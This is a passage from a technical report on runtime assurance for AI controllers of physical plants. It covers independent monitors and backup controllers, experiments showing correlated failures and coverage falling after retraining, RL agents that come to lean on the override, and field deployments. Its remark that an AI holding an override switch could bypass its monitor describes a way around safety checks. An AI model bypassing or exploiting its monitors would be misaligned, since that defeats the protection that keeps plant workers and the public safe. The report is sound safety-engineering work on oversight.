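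If the simple channel is perfect and the shared doubts are unfounded, no number of demands will expose a design fault. The chance that a design fault causes an accident during the plant's life is therefore at most *C* + *P*_B. With *P*_B at 0.001, that is about 0.1%, whether the AI causes two demands or 2,000. By comparison, a channel that fails on one demand in 1,000 has about a 4% chance of failing at least once in 40 demands and an 86% chance in 2,000.

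The same reasoning helps when a monitor watches the AI continuously. Littlewood and Rushby's bound here is *M* + *F*_A × *P*_B, where *M* is the failure rate of anything the monitor shares with the controller, such as a sensor, and *F*_A is the rate at which the controller would break a safety requirement. For an AI without credit, *F*_A has no upper limit, so the formula gives no useful rate. The lifetime bound still holds, but the claim of perfection must also cover the backup controller, because Littlewood and Rushby's model covers events only up to the monitor's alarm.

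These bounds cover only design faults, because Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures for simplicity. A perfectly designed valve can still stick. If it sticks on an average of one demand in 1,000, it will probably do so at least once when an AI causes 2,000 demands, so the owner still needs the latch and the counter. Estimating *P*_B also requires judgement. Testing and formal proof can support a low figure, though a single failure in testing would invalidate it. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that when they wrote, nobody had experience of assessing probabilities of imperfection.

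A monitor can also perfectly implement a rule that is wrong. In 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor received roll rates above 40 degrees a second. Its designers had thought such rates impossible and had specified that it should treat them as a sign of a faulty data connection. The rates were real, but the monitor reset the connection as specified, and the main flight displays went blank for a time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore exclude the quality of the rule from *P*_B and treat it as a reliability that varies from one demand to another. That reliability, like a monitor's coverage, could fall if an AI took the plant into conditions that the rule's designers had never considered.

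## Experiments on monitors, backups and diverse software

The calculations for pairs of channels and for monitored controllers both depend on how often one part fails where the other is weak. This frequency cannot be derived from theory, so researchers have to measure it, along with the number of demands that an AI places on its backup. They have studied both with student programs, simulated vehicles and, in a few cases, small robots.

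### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers who run several programs in parallel and take a majority vote hope that separate programmers will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple anti-missile program. The program examines simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked without discussing the project, and 27 programs passed the 200 random test cases required to enter the experiment.

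Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared all 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. If the radar detected something unusual every ten minutes, a million inputs would cover about 20 years of operation. Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

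The programs did not fail independently. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some pairs failed together far more often than the average pair. One Irvine program failed on all 323 of the inputs on which one Virginia program failed. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

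The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of hard demands. If three points lie on a line, the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, so a program can check for a line by calculating one angle. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding that the specification required. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

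Voting still helped. The average program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on 4 in 100,000. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on only about 1 in a million.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of voting between programs, rejected the result, as did three former students, Michael Lyu, John Kelly and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had not used the technique properly because the programmers were students with no prescribed method, the specification was only six pages long, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. A UCLA study with stricter rules had found just one pair of identical faults among the 82 it removed before acceptance.

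Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 cases only screened programs the students had already tested. They also pointed out that the UCLA study had counted identical faults in the code, whereas a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which two quite different faults can cause. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed much of the design, which left the programs less room to differ.

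Knight and Leveson's best argument was a replication. A group led by Eckhardt at NASA, which included Kelly, tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. The programmers had used a method close to UCLA's, and the group also found that the programs did not fail independently. The objection about scale is still fair, because the 1986 programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines and all solved one problem. Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for that problem, and that nobody should assume independence for a critical system without evidence.

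Butler and Finelli examine the limits of such experiments in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no experiment, however large, can justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They used five agent systems with 23 language models and asked each combination for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs had no failures on a million inputs.

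Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using different programming languages did not prevent this. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification referred to the smallest circle that contains them. These circles are different when the points form a long, thin triangle.

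Majority voting between three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong support for the technique. But more than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times. Voting mainly removed that program's influence and did little about a mistake that many programs shared. The totals are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs, where any trio that includes two of them would outvote the correct answer. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex, one of the agent systems, failed. Any one of them would have done better than the average voting trio, though nobody could have known that before the million tests.

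Newer models may avoid the mistake about circles but still share other mistakes. An owner who asks two AI agents to write a monitor and a backup from one specification should therefore not count the two programs as independent, however different their code looks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes separate measures of how much programs differ in their code and whether they fail on the same inputs.

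### A safer driver in a less safe car

The example in which retraining an AI reduced its monitor's coverage used invented numbers. Terrosi and colleagues looked for the effect in a driving simulator. They saved a neural-network driver at five stages of training and paired each version with the same monitor, which used no machine learning. The monitor located obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and braked if the car came too close to one for its speed.

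Each version of the driver attempted the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The lightest traffic consisted of 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. A trip ended at the destination or with a crash. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. If the monitor had been on for the whole trip, an early false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same hazard.

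The table gives crashes per kilometre without the monitor, then with it. The coverage, in brackets, is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

| Traffic | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.95 → 0.228 (76%) | 0.50 → 0.120 (76%) | 0.66 → 0.205 (69%) | 0.54 → 0.151 (72%) | 0.29 → 0.125 (57%) |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.95 → 0.257 (73%) | 0.48 → 0.130 (73%) | 0.68 → 0.204 (70%) | 0.64 → 0.218 (66%) | 0.32 → 0.147 (54%) |
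| Twice the vehicles | 0.96 → 0.278 (71%) | 0.69 → 0.173 (75%) | 0.76 → 0.220 (71%) | 0.79 → 0.213 (73%) | 0.51 → 0.204 (60%) |
| Twice both | 0.97 → 0.262 (73%) | 0.74 → 0.192 (74%) | 0.79 → 0.237 (70%) | 0.80 → 0.240 (70%) | 0.55 → 0.220 (60%) |

At every traffic level, the stage 5 driver crashed less often than the stage 2 driver without the monitor, but more often with it. The difference in light traffic is too small to mean much. It is clear with twice the vehicles, where the stage 5 driver caused 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. As in the invented example, a larger share of the remaining hazards were too hard for the monitor. An owner who assumed the monitor's coverage was the same at stage 5 as at stage 2 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174.

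The monitor also raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps that needed no intervention. At ten steps a second, that is two to six steps a minute, though several consecutive steps may belong to one alarm. Passengers would not tolerate such braking for long, and it could cause rear-end collisions. The experiment did not include such collisions, so its results leave out any crashes the monitor might cause.

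The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so the study gives little evidence of how common the effect is in mature products, and Terrosi and colleagues do not suggest that their numbers apply to real vehicles. The study does show that the effect can happen without anyone arranging it. A safety case therefore cannot assume that the monitor's coverage will stay the same when the AI changes, or that a better driver means a safer car. The owner has to test the AI and the monitor together after every change to the AI, or use a monitor with a proof that covers every state.

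### Retraining the AI while the backup drives

In the original Simplex architecture, an AI that made a dangerous proposal stayed switched off until a person re-enabled it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, designed a version that returns control automatically and uses the interruption to correct the AI:

1. The neural network proposes a command that would take the system out of its recoverable region. The backup takes over, and the network receives a large penalty for the command, which the plant never carries out.
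2. While the backup is in control, the network goes on proposing commands. A simulation predicts one step ahead what each would have done, and the network learns from the predicted results.
3. The network gets control back when the system is far enough from danger, or when a simulation shows that it would not trigger the backup again soon.

The first example was a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. At full speed, the backup took over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 41 cm. The network regained control only when every obstacle was at least 81 cm away. As with the tank's two thresholds, the gap between these distances prevents control from constantly switching back and forth.

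The backup took over on 456 of the rover's 10,000 trips, which produced about 71,000 rounds of retraining. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action on 100 trips and reached the target on 865. Afterwards the figures were 8 and 970. But the number of trips on which the rover ran out of time rose from 35 to 50 before falling to 22. Ordinary training with three million more samples achieved less.

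The second example was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. Nothing can remove insulin after an overdose, so the backup can only protect the patient by switching off the pump early enough. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network at first, and it made unrecoverable proposals in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it made none.

This works only if the network's training includes its own mistakes, because the backup's corrections alone don't show that the original command was wrong. In a third experiment, with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some networks only on the corrected commands. Those networks proposed an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs, typically after about 15 steps. Networks that received a penalty for the original command proposed none in 500 steps.

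These results come from simulations in which the predictions used the same equations as the simulated rover or patient. A real patient would not match the equations so well. Retraining is also limited by the monitor's coverage. The network learns only from hazards that the monitor detects, so retraining may remove those and leave any kinds that the monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues raise the same possibility as a question for future work. The problem does not arise if the monitor's rule provably covers every dangerous state, as Phan and colleagues require.

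### What an AI learns when the override is always there

An override can also protect a plant while an AI learns to control it from scratch, but the AI might come to use the override as part of its normal method. To test this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 AI agents in simulation. They compared several kinds of override, two learning algorithms and different ways of telling the agent about interventions, with ten agents for each combination.

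In the main task, a spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 metres a second. The override enforced a speed limit that fell as the two drew closer. The table shows how often agents docked successfully after training with the type of override that predicts whether the backup could still recover.

| Task | Penalty for each intervention in training | Success with the override | Success after its removal |
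|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the easier task of balancing a pendulum, agents did equally well with and without the override. Even in the two-dimensional docking task, only some of the ten agents became dependent on the override, and which ones did varied with the random numbers used in training. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence. Penalizing interventions reduces the risk but does not remove it.

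Agents can depend on an override even when removing it barely changes their success rate. With another kind of override, which compares the state with a safe region worked out in advance, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with the override and 83% without it. But the override had intervened on about 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and after its removal the spacecraft broke a speed limit on about two-thirds of the steps. Agents trained with a penalty needed about one intervention in a run of 710 steps.

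A safety case that takes no credit for the AI can remain valid despite dependence if it allows for the extra demands. In this experiment, slightly changing the training reward altered the number of demands by a factor of more than 200, even though the task and the override stayed the same. An owner therefore cannot use an estimate of demands from one trained agent for the next.

The best agents overall trained without an override and received a penalty for breaking the safety rules. This method works well in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For real equipment, Hamilton and colleagues recommend an override with a penalty. Agents that learned only from corrected commands did worst. With the second kind of override, they never docked, and the override acted on almost every step. This agrees with the pendulum result of Phan and colleagues.

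An override can also improve what the AI learns. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. It reports that without the override and its penalty, the agents needed between 1.3 and 1.8 times as many updates to control a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a small drone. In another test, with the waiting time fixed, the override acted on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps, so the learned controller had little real control.

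### How much of the time the AI is in control

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested four learned steering controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a monitor and a conventional backup controller. Twenty times a second, the monitor calculated everywhere the car could be in the next second if it held its current command. If any of those positions touched a wall or an obstacle, the backup took over. The AI regained control after 25 safe proposals in a row.

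The table shows the average share of the time that each AI drove at 1 metre a second.

| Learned controller | Simulation, open track | Simulation, six obstacles | Real car, narrow track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images, trained by imitation | 79% | 54% | 10% |
| Lidar, trained by imitation | 95% | 61% | 14% |
| Lidar, neural network trained by trial and error | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| Lidar, simpler model trained by trial and error | 50% | 46% | 24% |

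The real car made 80 runs without a collision. By the 3/*p* rule, that supports a claim of at most one collision in about 27 runs. The conventional controller did most of the driving, so the runs did little to test the AI's worst behaviour. Musau and colleagues give two reasons for the AI's small share of the driving. The AI controllers had learned in simulation and could not handle some of the differences they met on the real car. The real track was also less than a metre wide in most places, and a monitor that assumes a fixed steering angle for a whole second will predict a crash on almost any bend.

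The simulated car was less safe, crashing in 93 of 1,440 runs. More than half of the crashes happened at 1.5 metres a second with the two controllers trained by imitation. A longer prediction time prevented those crashes in later tests. The researchers had chosen a backup that avoided obstacles well but had not verified it, so the car could enter states where a collision was unavoidable.

A monitor with more computing power can leave the AI in control for longer. Maderbacher and colleagues started a simulated racing car with a small region of states that they had proved safe. Whenever the AI was about to leave the region, the monitor tried to prove that the backup could also recover from the new states, and if it succeeded, the AI kept control. Each proof took less than a second. When the monitor added small pieces to the region, it made 2,945 extensions and the backup took over 123 times.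 With pieces four times as wide, it needed only 803 extensions, but more attempts failed and the backup took over 268 times. The first lap needed the most proofs, but later laps still needed about 40 each, because the car did not finish a lap exactly where it had started. An AI that kept learning and changed its path would need new proofs, though the car's safety would not depend on them.

### Where the experiments agree with the proofs

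According to the proofs, the system is safe under any controller if the model, the timing and the backup are right. None of these experiments contradicts that. The small car crashed in simulation with an unverified backup and with friction that differed from the hardware's. Similarly, the delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues strayed when its wheels slipped. The joint failures of the 27 programs also fit the theory of hard demands and contradict only the shortcut of multiplying failure rates.

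The proofs do not establish how often the backup will have to act. An owner who relies only on the theorem could install a safe system in which the AI is in control only a tenth of the time, or one that switches to the backup every minute and wears out the valves. Timing problems are just as easy to overlook, though they are easier to fix. On the racing car's ordinary Linux computer, the monitor exceeded a 10-millisecond limit in up to 1.7% of cycles and a 25-millisecond limit in fewer than 0.1%.

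The assumption about sensing is the one the experiments tested least. Hamilton and colleagues gave their controllers full knowledge of the state, as did Phan and colleagues. Musau and colleagues gave the monitor the positions of the walls and obstacles in advance. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had to detect obstacles from lidar data, and it prevented between 54% and 76% of the crashes.

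## Trials and working installations

A few companies and laboratories have used learned controllers to run real equipment while leaving the conventional protection in place. The best-documented case in a hazardous process is a distillation column in Japan.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The chemical company JSR made butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, at its plant in Yokkaichi, where a distillation column separates it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves affect the column's liquid level and heat supply. Conventional controllers could not manage the valves well because rain, snow and changes in the outside temperature kept disturbing the column, so operators set both by hand. The case resembles the tank example that Bye took from a 2024 conference of the US nuclear regulator.

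Starting in January 2022, JSR and Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, let an AI operate the column's valves for 35 days (840 hours). The AI had learned by trial and error in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers had then compared its choices with past and live plant data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with them. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated account that includes interviews with the plant's staff, reports that operators also entered the AI's suggestions by hand before it got direct control.

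According to Yokogawa (2022), the plant's existing protection stayed in place. The AI worked through the existing control system, which had interlocks (rules that block an action unless set conditions hold) and operated together with emergency shutoff and fire protection equipment. The companies also planned in advance how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. This is close to the arrangement Winther and Fredriksen prefer, in which an AI is added to a plant that already has a protective system, except that here the old controller was a person. Staff said they could stop the AI and return to normal operation if something went wrong, presumably by setting the two valves by hand again, as Adelard would expect where no conventional controller can do the job.

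Yokogawa's published description does not distinguish interlocks inside the control system from equipment with its own sensors and valves. The distinction affects the safety claim because IEC 61511 limits the credit for protection layers inside an ordinary control system. An owner who wants to copy the arrangement should find out which layers are separate from the control system before relying on them.

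Yokogawa reported that "basically, no human intervention was required". However, one staff member remembers several phone calls during the month from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Neither account covers whether anyone did stop it, how often an interlock acted, or how close the level came to a dangerous value.

The products met their specifications, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. The AI kept the level within 5% of its target, and the team hoped to reduce the deviation to about 2%. The AI resumed control after a maintenance shutdown, and in March 2023 the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it after a field test of almost a year. It was still in routine use when the staff were interviewed.

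The two later accounts differ on whether the AI model was replaced after a maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. According to the staff's account, a new version took over in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. Both statements could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. A safety assessor would want to settle this because, if the model changed in April, the 35-day trial is evidence about a controller that no longer runs the column.

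### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa has since installed several AI agents, trained with the same learning method, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. They control the unit that uses a chemical called an amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Protective equipment is very important on such a unit because acid gases commonly include hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous.

Yokogawa (2025) says that the companies introduced the agents in three phases, extending them from section to section until they controlled the core of the process. The companies connected the agents to the plant's control system to use "the safety functions of the existing plant", but the announcement doesn't describe those functions further. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. Operators also intervened manually far less often, though Yokogawa gave no number.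 The detailed evaluation was still under way.

### Cooling systems

Google's data centre cooling installation is worth studying because its designers described the safeguards around the AI in more detail than the chemical companies did, although poor cooling is more likely to damage computers than to injure anyone.

Google's AI for data centre cooling at first only made recommendations, which cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Staff found that carrying them out took too much effort, so Google gave the AI direct control. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that every five minutes the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different actions would affect energy use, and sends its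 choice to the data centre. In the first nine months, the saving under direct control grew from 12% to around 30%. Google chose to keep the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, which an assessor would not value equally. One discards any action in which the AI has low confidence, which makes it a health monitor of the kind that Adelard considers hard to assure. Other mechanisms are easier to assess:

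- The local control system checks every command against its own limits before carrying it out.
- If the AI breaks a limit, the system switches to a neutral state.
- Conventional rules can take over from the AI, with a smooth transfer so that the equipment does not change abruptly.
- Operators can switch the AI off at any time.

Google published a graph of the energy savings, but Gamble and Gao do not report how many commands the local system rejected or how often the conventional rules took over.

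Outside reviewers disagree about whether this AI used reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it did, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) will not classify it that way without a public primary source showing that it did. The local checks are the same in either case.

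Google and its AI company DeepMind later tried a similar method on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites used building controls from Trane Technologies. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports both trials. Every five minutes, the AI chose 12 settings for the chillers and related equipment. The building's control system checked each setting and could change it before passing it on. According to the *Survey*, the AI also handed control back to the conventional controller when it could find no safe action.

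Each trial lasted three months. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran on alternate days, so weather and building occupancy were similar for both. The AI used 9% less energy in one trial and 13% less in the other, even though engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand.

The AI retrained every day on the data it had collected so far, so the trials are a working example of a controller that keeps learning in service while conventional checks stay in place. However, the consequences of a failure were mild.

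Luo and colleagues also come closer than any of the other operators to publishing a demand rate. The AI had to keep measurements such as temperatures and flows within 24 limits, though small violations were acceptable. A chart from one of the trials shows that the AI and the controller it replaced kept within each limit at comparable rates. Both broke some limits that the engineers had set too tightly. Exceeding such a limit is not the same as a demand on a shutdown system, so the figures can't be applied directly to a boiler. But the method would suit a boiler well, because it compares the two controllers on the same plant and in the same season.

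Building managers in the trials could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they found it very hard to write down every rule in advance. Some combinations of their rules also left the AI with no permitted action. A monitor can enforce only written rules, so its designer would face both problems.

The other problem is that some temperature sensors drifted during the trials, and the AI learned to correct for some error. This helps save energy, but a simple monitor reading the same sensor would not make the correction. Staff might also take longer to notice a faulty sensor if the plant kept running well despite it.

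### A research reactor in Indiana

In July 2026, researchers adjusted the power of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, from computers in Idaho. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the team first used an automatic control loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone on site having to move a control rod by hand.

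The physical arrangement is the strongest in this group. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a reactor whose control system sends out measurements through a data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction. Commands from outside go to a separate test rig in the reactor pool and cannot reach the reactor's three control rods. The rig has its own controller and a motor that moves an additional rod. This rod contains indium, a neutron-absorbing metal, and has only a small effect on the reactor.

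The design therefore combines a separate protective system with a physical limit on what the AI can do. Non-interference is also easier to show than on most plants, because the AI cannot send commands to the reactor's own controls. To complete the argument, the owner would have to show that the reactor stays safe however the AI moves the additional rod, even at the motor's top speed. Theos and colleagues have measured how strongly the rod affects the reactor at each position, which is much of what this requires.

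Chatzidakis (2026), associate director of the reactor, describes further limits in the software for a semi-autonomous control scheme. Fixed rules restrict the actions that the AI may consider. A neural network then predicts the result of each remaining action, and the software rules out any that it predicts would exceed a safety constraint. These predictions may well prevent mistakes, but a safety case would need evidence that they are correct. It is much easier to establish that the additional rod has only a small effect, because that depends only on the rod's material and range of movement.

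The laboratory emphasises that the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". Its announcement does not mention how long the AI was in control or whether the safety controls ever had to act. The laboratory says that the learned model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics, but does not make clear how much of the rod's movement the model decided. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) repeats the laboratory's account and adds no independent measurements. PUR-1 produces no electricity that a better controller could save, so the benefit for the researchers was a new way to run experiments.

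Learned controllers have also worked on fusion experiments. *Scaling Science* (2026) cites one that learned in simulation and then controlled the plasma (hot gas) in a real tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, at 10,000 cycles a second. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Reinforces Stability in Fusion Energy Production, Reducing Plasma Disruptions* reports that Jaemin Seo, SangKyeun Kim and Egemen Kolemen used AI to prevent plasma instability at DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion facility in the United States. No person could react fast enough to take over from such controllers, so any backup has to be automatic. These experiments are weak evidence about protecting people, however, because a plasma that goes out of control can damage the machine but then cools and dissipates by itself.

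### An override for fighter pilots

The F-16 fighter has had a conventional override since 2014, although the controller it overrides is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls it up if the pilot has not. Pilots may fail to pull up because high acceleration has made them faint, or because they are disoriented or concentrating too hard on a target. Auto GCAS needs no information about the cause because it acts on the aircraft's path, just as a monitor on the solvent tank would act on the level.

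According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) was developed because pilots flying working aircraft into the ground accounted for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force began installing the system in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. The highest published count, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, is in *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably an earlier total. Technicians were still maintaining the system in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

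The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often have to fly low and dive steeply, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment when it can still recover the aircraft, which leaves a small margin for error. Even so, the Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98% of fatal crashes of this kind.

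The Air Force, unlike the operators of the AI installations, has published a count of demands, at least from testing. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3/*p* rule, that supports a claim of at most one failure in about 560 demands. The flights averaged 16 pull-ups each, so the test crews must have provoked them deliberately, and the dives they chose may have been easier to recover from than an unconscious pilot's.

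The count of saves is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only successes. To calculate the system's coverage in service, an assessor would also need to know how many aircraft with Auto GCAS hit the ground. The designers' second aim was to avoid unnecessary pull-ups, and a count of those would show whether they achieved it.

Auto GCAS's record would not transfer directly to an AI pilot, even with the same system in the same aircraft. Human pilots very rarely need it to intervene. The Air Force had Auto GCAS on more than 600 F-16s by 2016, so a dozen saves over several years means that a typical aircraft would fly for centuries between them. If an AI dived at the ground once a week and Auto GCAS failed to stop one dive in 560, the aircraft would crash after about 11 years on average. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can also override Auto GCAS. That makes sense for a person,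 who may have information the system lacks. An AI with the same switch could bypass its monitor, which the no-bypass rule of Wan and colleagues forbids.

### What the operators have not published

None of the announcements and papers about these AI installations reports how often the AI placed a demand on a protective system, which an assessor would need to know to calculate an accident rate. They also do not include the safety case, if there was one. Yokogawa says that existing safety functions kept the plants safe, but does not say whether anyone checked that those functions could handle a new source of demands.

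The table shows the strongest claim each run could support, on the generous assumption that no demand occurred. The right-hand column follows from the 3/*p* rule.

| Installation | Time under AI control | Highest demand rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation column, first trial | 35 days | 31 a year |
| Distillation column, longer field test | Almost a year | Just over 3 a year |
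| Each of the two building cooling trials | About 45 days | 24 a year |
| Google's data centres | About nine months by mid-2018, number of sites not given | Unknown |
| Fadhili gas plant | Not given | Unknown |
| PUR-1 reactor | Not given | Unknown |

The plant in the earlier calculations could tolerate only 0.1 demands a year, so even the best of these runs falls short by a factor of about 30. One of the column's staff put the AI's reliability at 100%, which nobody could establish in so short a time. The runs rule out the worst controllers, at least in the conditions they covered. An AI that averaged one demand a day would almost certainly have caused one within 35 days, but an AI that averaged one a month would have had about a one-in-three chance of completing the trial without any.

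An owner also cannot learn from a run without demands whether the protective system would work. For that, the owner still depends on the design of the equipment and on regular tests, as before the AI was installed.

Almost all the evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the AI's success. Yokogawa sells the AI that it reports on, and the plant's owner chose to adopt it. The research firm IoT Analytics supported the claim that this was the first formal adoption of its kind, but it worked from public sources and did not assess the AI's performance. Luo and colleagues describe their methods and difficulties openly enough for others to criticise the work, but they all worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane. The *Survey*, an outside source, is cautious and treats their work as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting deployment.

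Industrial control systems normally record every trip and every change of controller, so the operators probably already have most of the data needed for better evidence. The distillation column would be a good place to start, because people ran it by hand for years before the AI took over. Yokogawa says that the AI made the plant safer by preventing human error. ENEOS Materials could test that claim by publishing the number of trips and emergency interventions per year before and after the change, along with the date each new version of the AI went into service.

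## Accidents in which the independent protection was missing or defeated

An owner who adds an AI to a working plant usually relies on protection that is already there. In four well-documented cases, the protection people relied on was missing, disabled or open to attack. Only one of them, the fatal crash of a self-driving test car in 2018, involves machine learning. The other three matter because the argument for using an uncertified AI depends on the same kinds of equipment. These cases can show how independent protection fails but not how often, because nobody publishes an investigation when a high-level switch closes a valve on time.

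### A radiotherapy machine without its interlocks

Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients in the United States and Canada received massive overdoses from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* by Leveson and Turner (1993), draws on lawsuits and government agency files.

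The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both could run without their computers, which only added convenience, and both retained their hardware interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

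The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and each required a different turntable position. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software moved the turntable to the electron position but kept other settings for X-rays, and it had no check for such a mismatch. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. That much radiation overwhelmed the dose sensors, so the screen showed an underdose. The operator, who was used to harmless interruptions, pressed the key to continue, and the patient felt a second shock. He died five months later. A second patient in Tyler died after the same sequence of events occurred in April.

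Leveson and Turner report that Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on an older model, the Therac-20, tripped whenever a new class of students started using it. He traced this to the same programming error that was behind the Tyler accidents with the Therac-25. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits, which the Therac-25 lacked, kept the beam off.

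The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence for its protective circuits, not for its software. The same is true of the clean record of an AI that has run for years behind a shutdown system. An owner who removed the shutdown system because of that record would be repeating AECL's mistake.

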